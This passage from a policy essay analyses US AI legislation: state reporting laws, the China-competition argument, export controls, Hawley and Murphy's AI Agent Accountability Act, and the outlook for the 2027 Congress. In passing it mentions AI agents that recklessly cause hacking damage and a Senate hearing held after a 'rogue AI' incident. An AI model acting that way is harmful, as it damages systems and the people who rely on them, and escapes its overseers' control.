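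Semafor describes the Illinois law as relatively strong and reports that Anthropic supports it. OpenAI urged Congress to build on that law and other state measures as part of what it called "reverse federalism". A year earlier, Altman had opposed requiring approval before release, so the Illinois law probably contains no such requirement.

Even the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would not have required a license. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, has since won a seat in the House. According to Crowell & Moring, his announced agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

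Leaving out the license probably helped these laws pass, since a company can comply with a reporting law without delaying a product. But the three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures, so comparing them with a divided or Republican Congress cannot isolate the effect of omitting the license.

The state laws still give critics no decision to contest, but they offer the public more than most of the federal licensing bills would have. Anyone can read a published safety framework, and California's emergency office must accept incident reports from the public, an idea that later appeared in the FRONTIER Act.

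### The race with China

Opponents of federal rules often cited competition with China. Johnson warned that if Congress "hyper-regulate[d]" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", according to AFP's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott made similar points at a hearing the next day.

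The argument about competition with China is strongest against long licensing hearings, because Chinese laboratories would not have to wait for them. A 30-day review by the National Security Agency would delay American companies much less, but the politicians who invoked China rarely distinguished between the two. They also did not explain why a company would lose ground by withholding a model on official advice, when several companies withheld models for their own safety reasons in 2026 and lost none.

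Congress also did not object to tight government control of AI in transactions with China. In November 2026 Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defense bill. That month a House committee chairman released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Such records are normally confidential, and the public could see these only because the chairman chose to release them.

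Competition with China therefore looks more like a reason opponents gave for a position they already held than a separate cause. But it did let a senator vote against domestic rules and for export controls without appearing inconsistent, and of the two, only the export controls advanced.

### Hawley turns back to lawsuits

Sponsors have limited attention, and Hawley increasingly turned his to liability, which he had preferred in 2023. In October 2026 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that it would apply the main federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to build reasonable safeguards.

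The bill improves on a plain right to sue for compensation because federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an attempted offence, sometimes before any damage occurs. But it covers only hacking, so the microbiologist worried about pathogens could not use it.

Hawley was partly reacting to the companies. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he said that the executives who were warning about AI also wanted an antitrust exemption, permission to collaborate and a role in writing the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to MeriTalk. The companies' support, which had helped make licensing respectable three years earlier, now made Hawley, a former sponsor, suspicious.

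He still supported the older bill, though, and in mid-September he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their 2025 testing program, arguing that industry-led evaluations "are not enough". In his newspaper article proposing liability for agents, he also called for mandatory testing before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) had attacked the testing bill, saying it would allow the government to nationalize AI companies. The bill only asks officials to study nationalization as one option, but mentioning it made the bill easier for opponents to attack.

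*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the September 30 hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The proposal at the hearing most relevant to the public came from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He asked the government and AI companies to publish more about what models can do, how well the safeguards work and what goes wrong, and several senators agreed.

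### Whether participation rights made a difference

Participation rights for outsiders are very unlikely to have caused the bills to fail, because the bills contained almost none. The Warren–Graham bill, which gave outsiders the most rights, died in committee, as did bills that gave them none. Cruz and Paul's objections on the Senate floor concerned the new board's power, the breadth of the duties, state law and China.

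A right to intervene might instead have increased support for a licensing bill. A group such as Public Citizen, which spent years as an intervenor in nuclear cases, might have campaigned harder for a bill that gave it a similar role in AI. The right might also have won over some of the critics who feared regulatory capture. None of the licensing bills' sponsors included one, so nobody knows whether it would have won votes.

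Congress's process was not much more open than the agencies it was designing. Schumer's forums were closed, the Cruz–Klobuchar talks were private and two of the bills went to the floor without a hearing on their text. Obernolte and Trahan did publish a draft for comment before introducing their bill, which was tougher than the draft.

### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. These results do not show that the public wants models licensed, because the poll question combined AI with data centers, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed concerned data centers. Voters have not had a similar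 direct say over the models that run in those data centers.

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Every bill still pending then will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers and with different committee chairs.

Several members have plans that go further than the bills of 2026. Crowell & Moring lists a framework from Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, that would create an independent AI safety agency and ban superintelligence. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

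Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has promised a bill to create a "national federal charter" for AI companies, similar to the charters for banks (News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*). A bank charter is a license for a company, and the comparison is promising for outsiders. An applicant for a national bank charter must publish a notice, the regulator normally takes comments for 30 days, and anyone may ask for a hearing, though the regulator can refuse. None of the AI licensing plans since 2023 has offered the public as much opportunity to participate in an individual application. It is unknown whether Jayapal's bill will copy that part of banking law.

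Democrats disagree about who should write the law. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to handle AI in one place, and complained of a perception that "we haven't done anything". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee, while Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, both in line to chair committees, would not commit, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz said taking the subject away from committees such as his "makes no sense".

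In the House, Lieu had proposed a select committee to his party's leaders, and some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said which arrangement he preferred.

A single committee would avoid the rivalry that helped stall the 2023 plans. It would also give outsiders one place to send evidence and one set of hearings to follow. But select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, and one that could only study the subject would resemble the committee Rand Paul offered Kennedy.

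The larger obstacle is still a lack of votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Hawley, who already supports mandatory testing, is an obvious candidate, and Cruz said in November that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. With every member voting, Democrats would be 31 votes short of the 290 needed in the House and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate.

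Sponsors could instead attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, as members of both parties were doing in late 2026 when they tried to add chip controls to the defense bill. This is probably the most practical route while Trump is in office. Party leaders settle the final text of such bills largely in private and under a deadline, and a clause about hearings or public comment would be easy to trade away.
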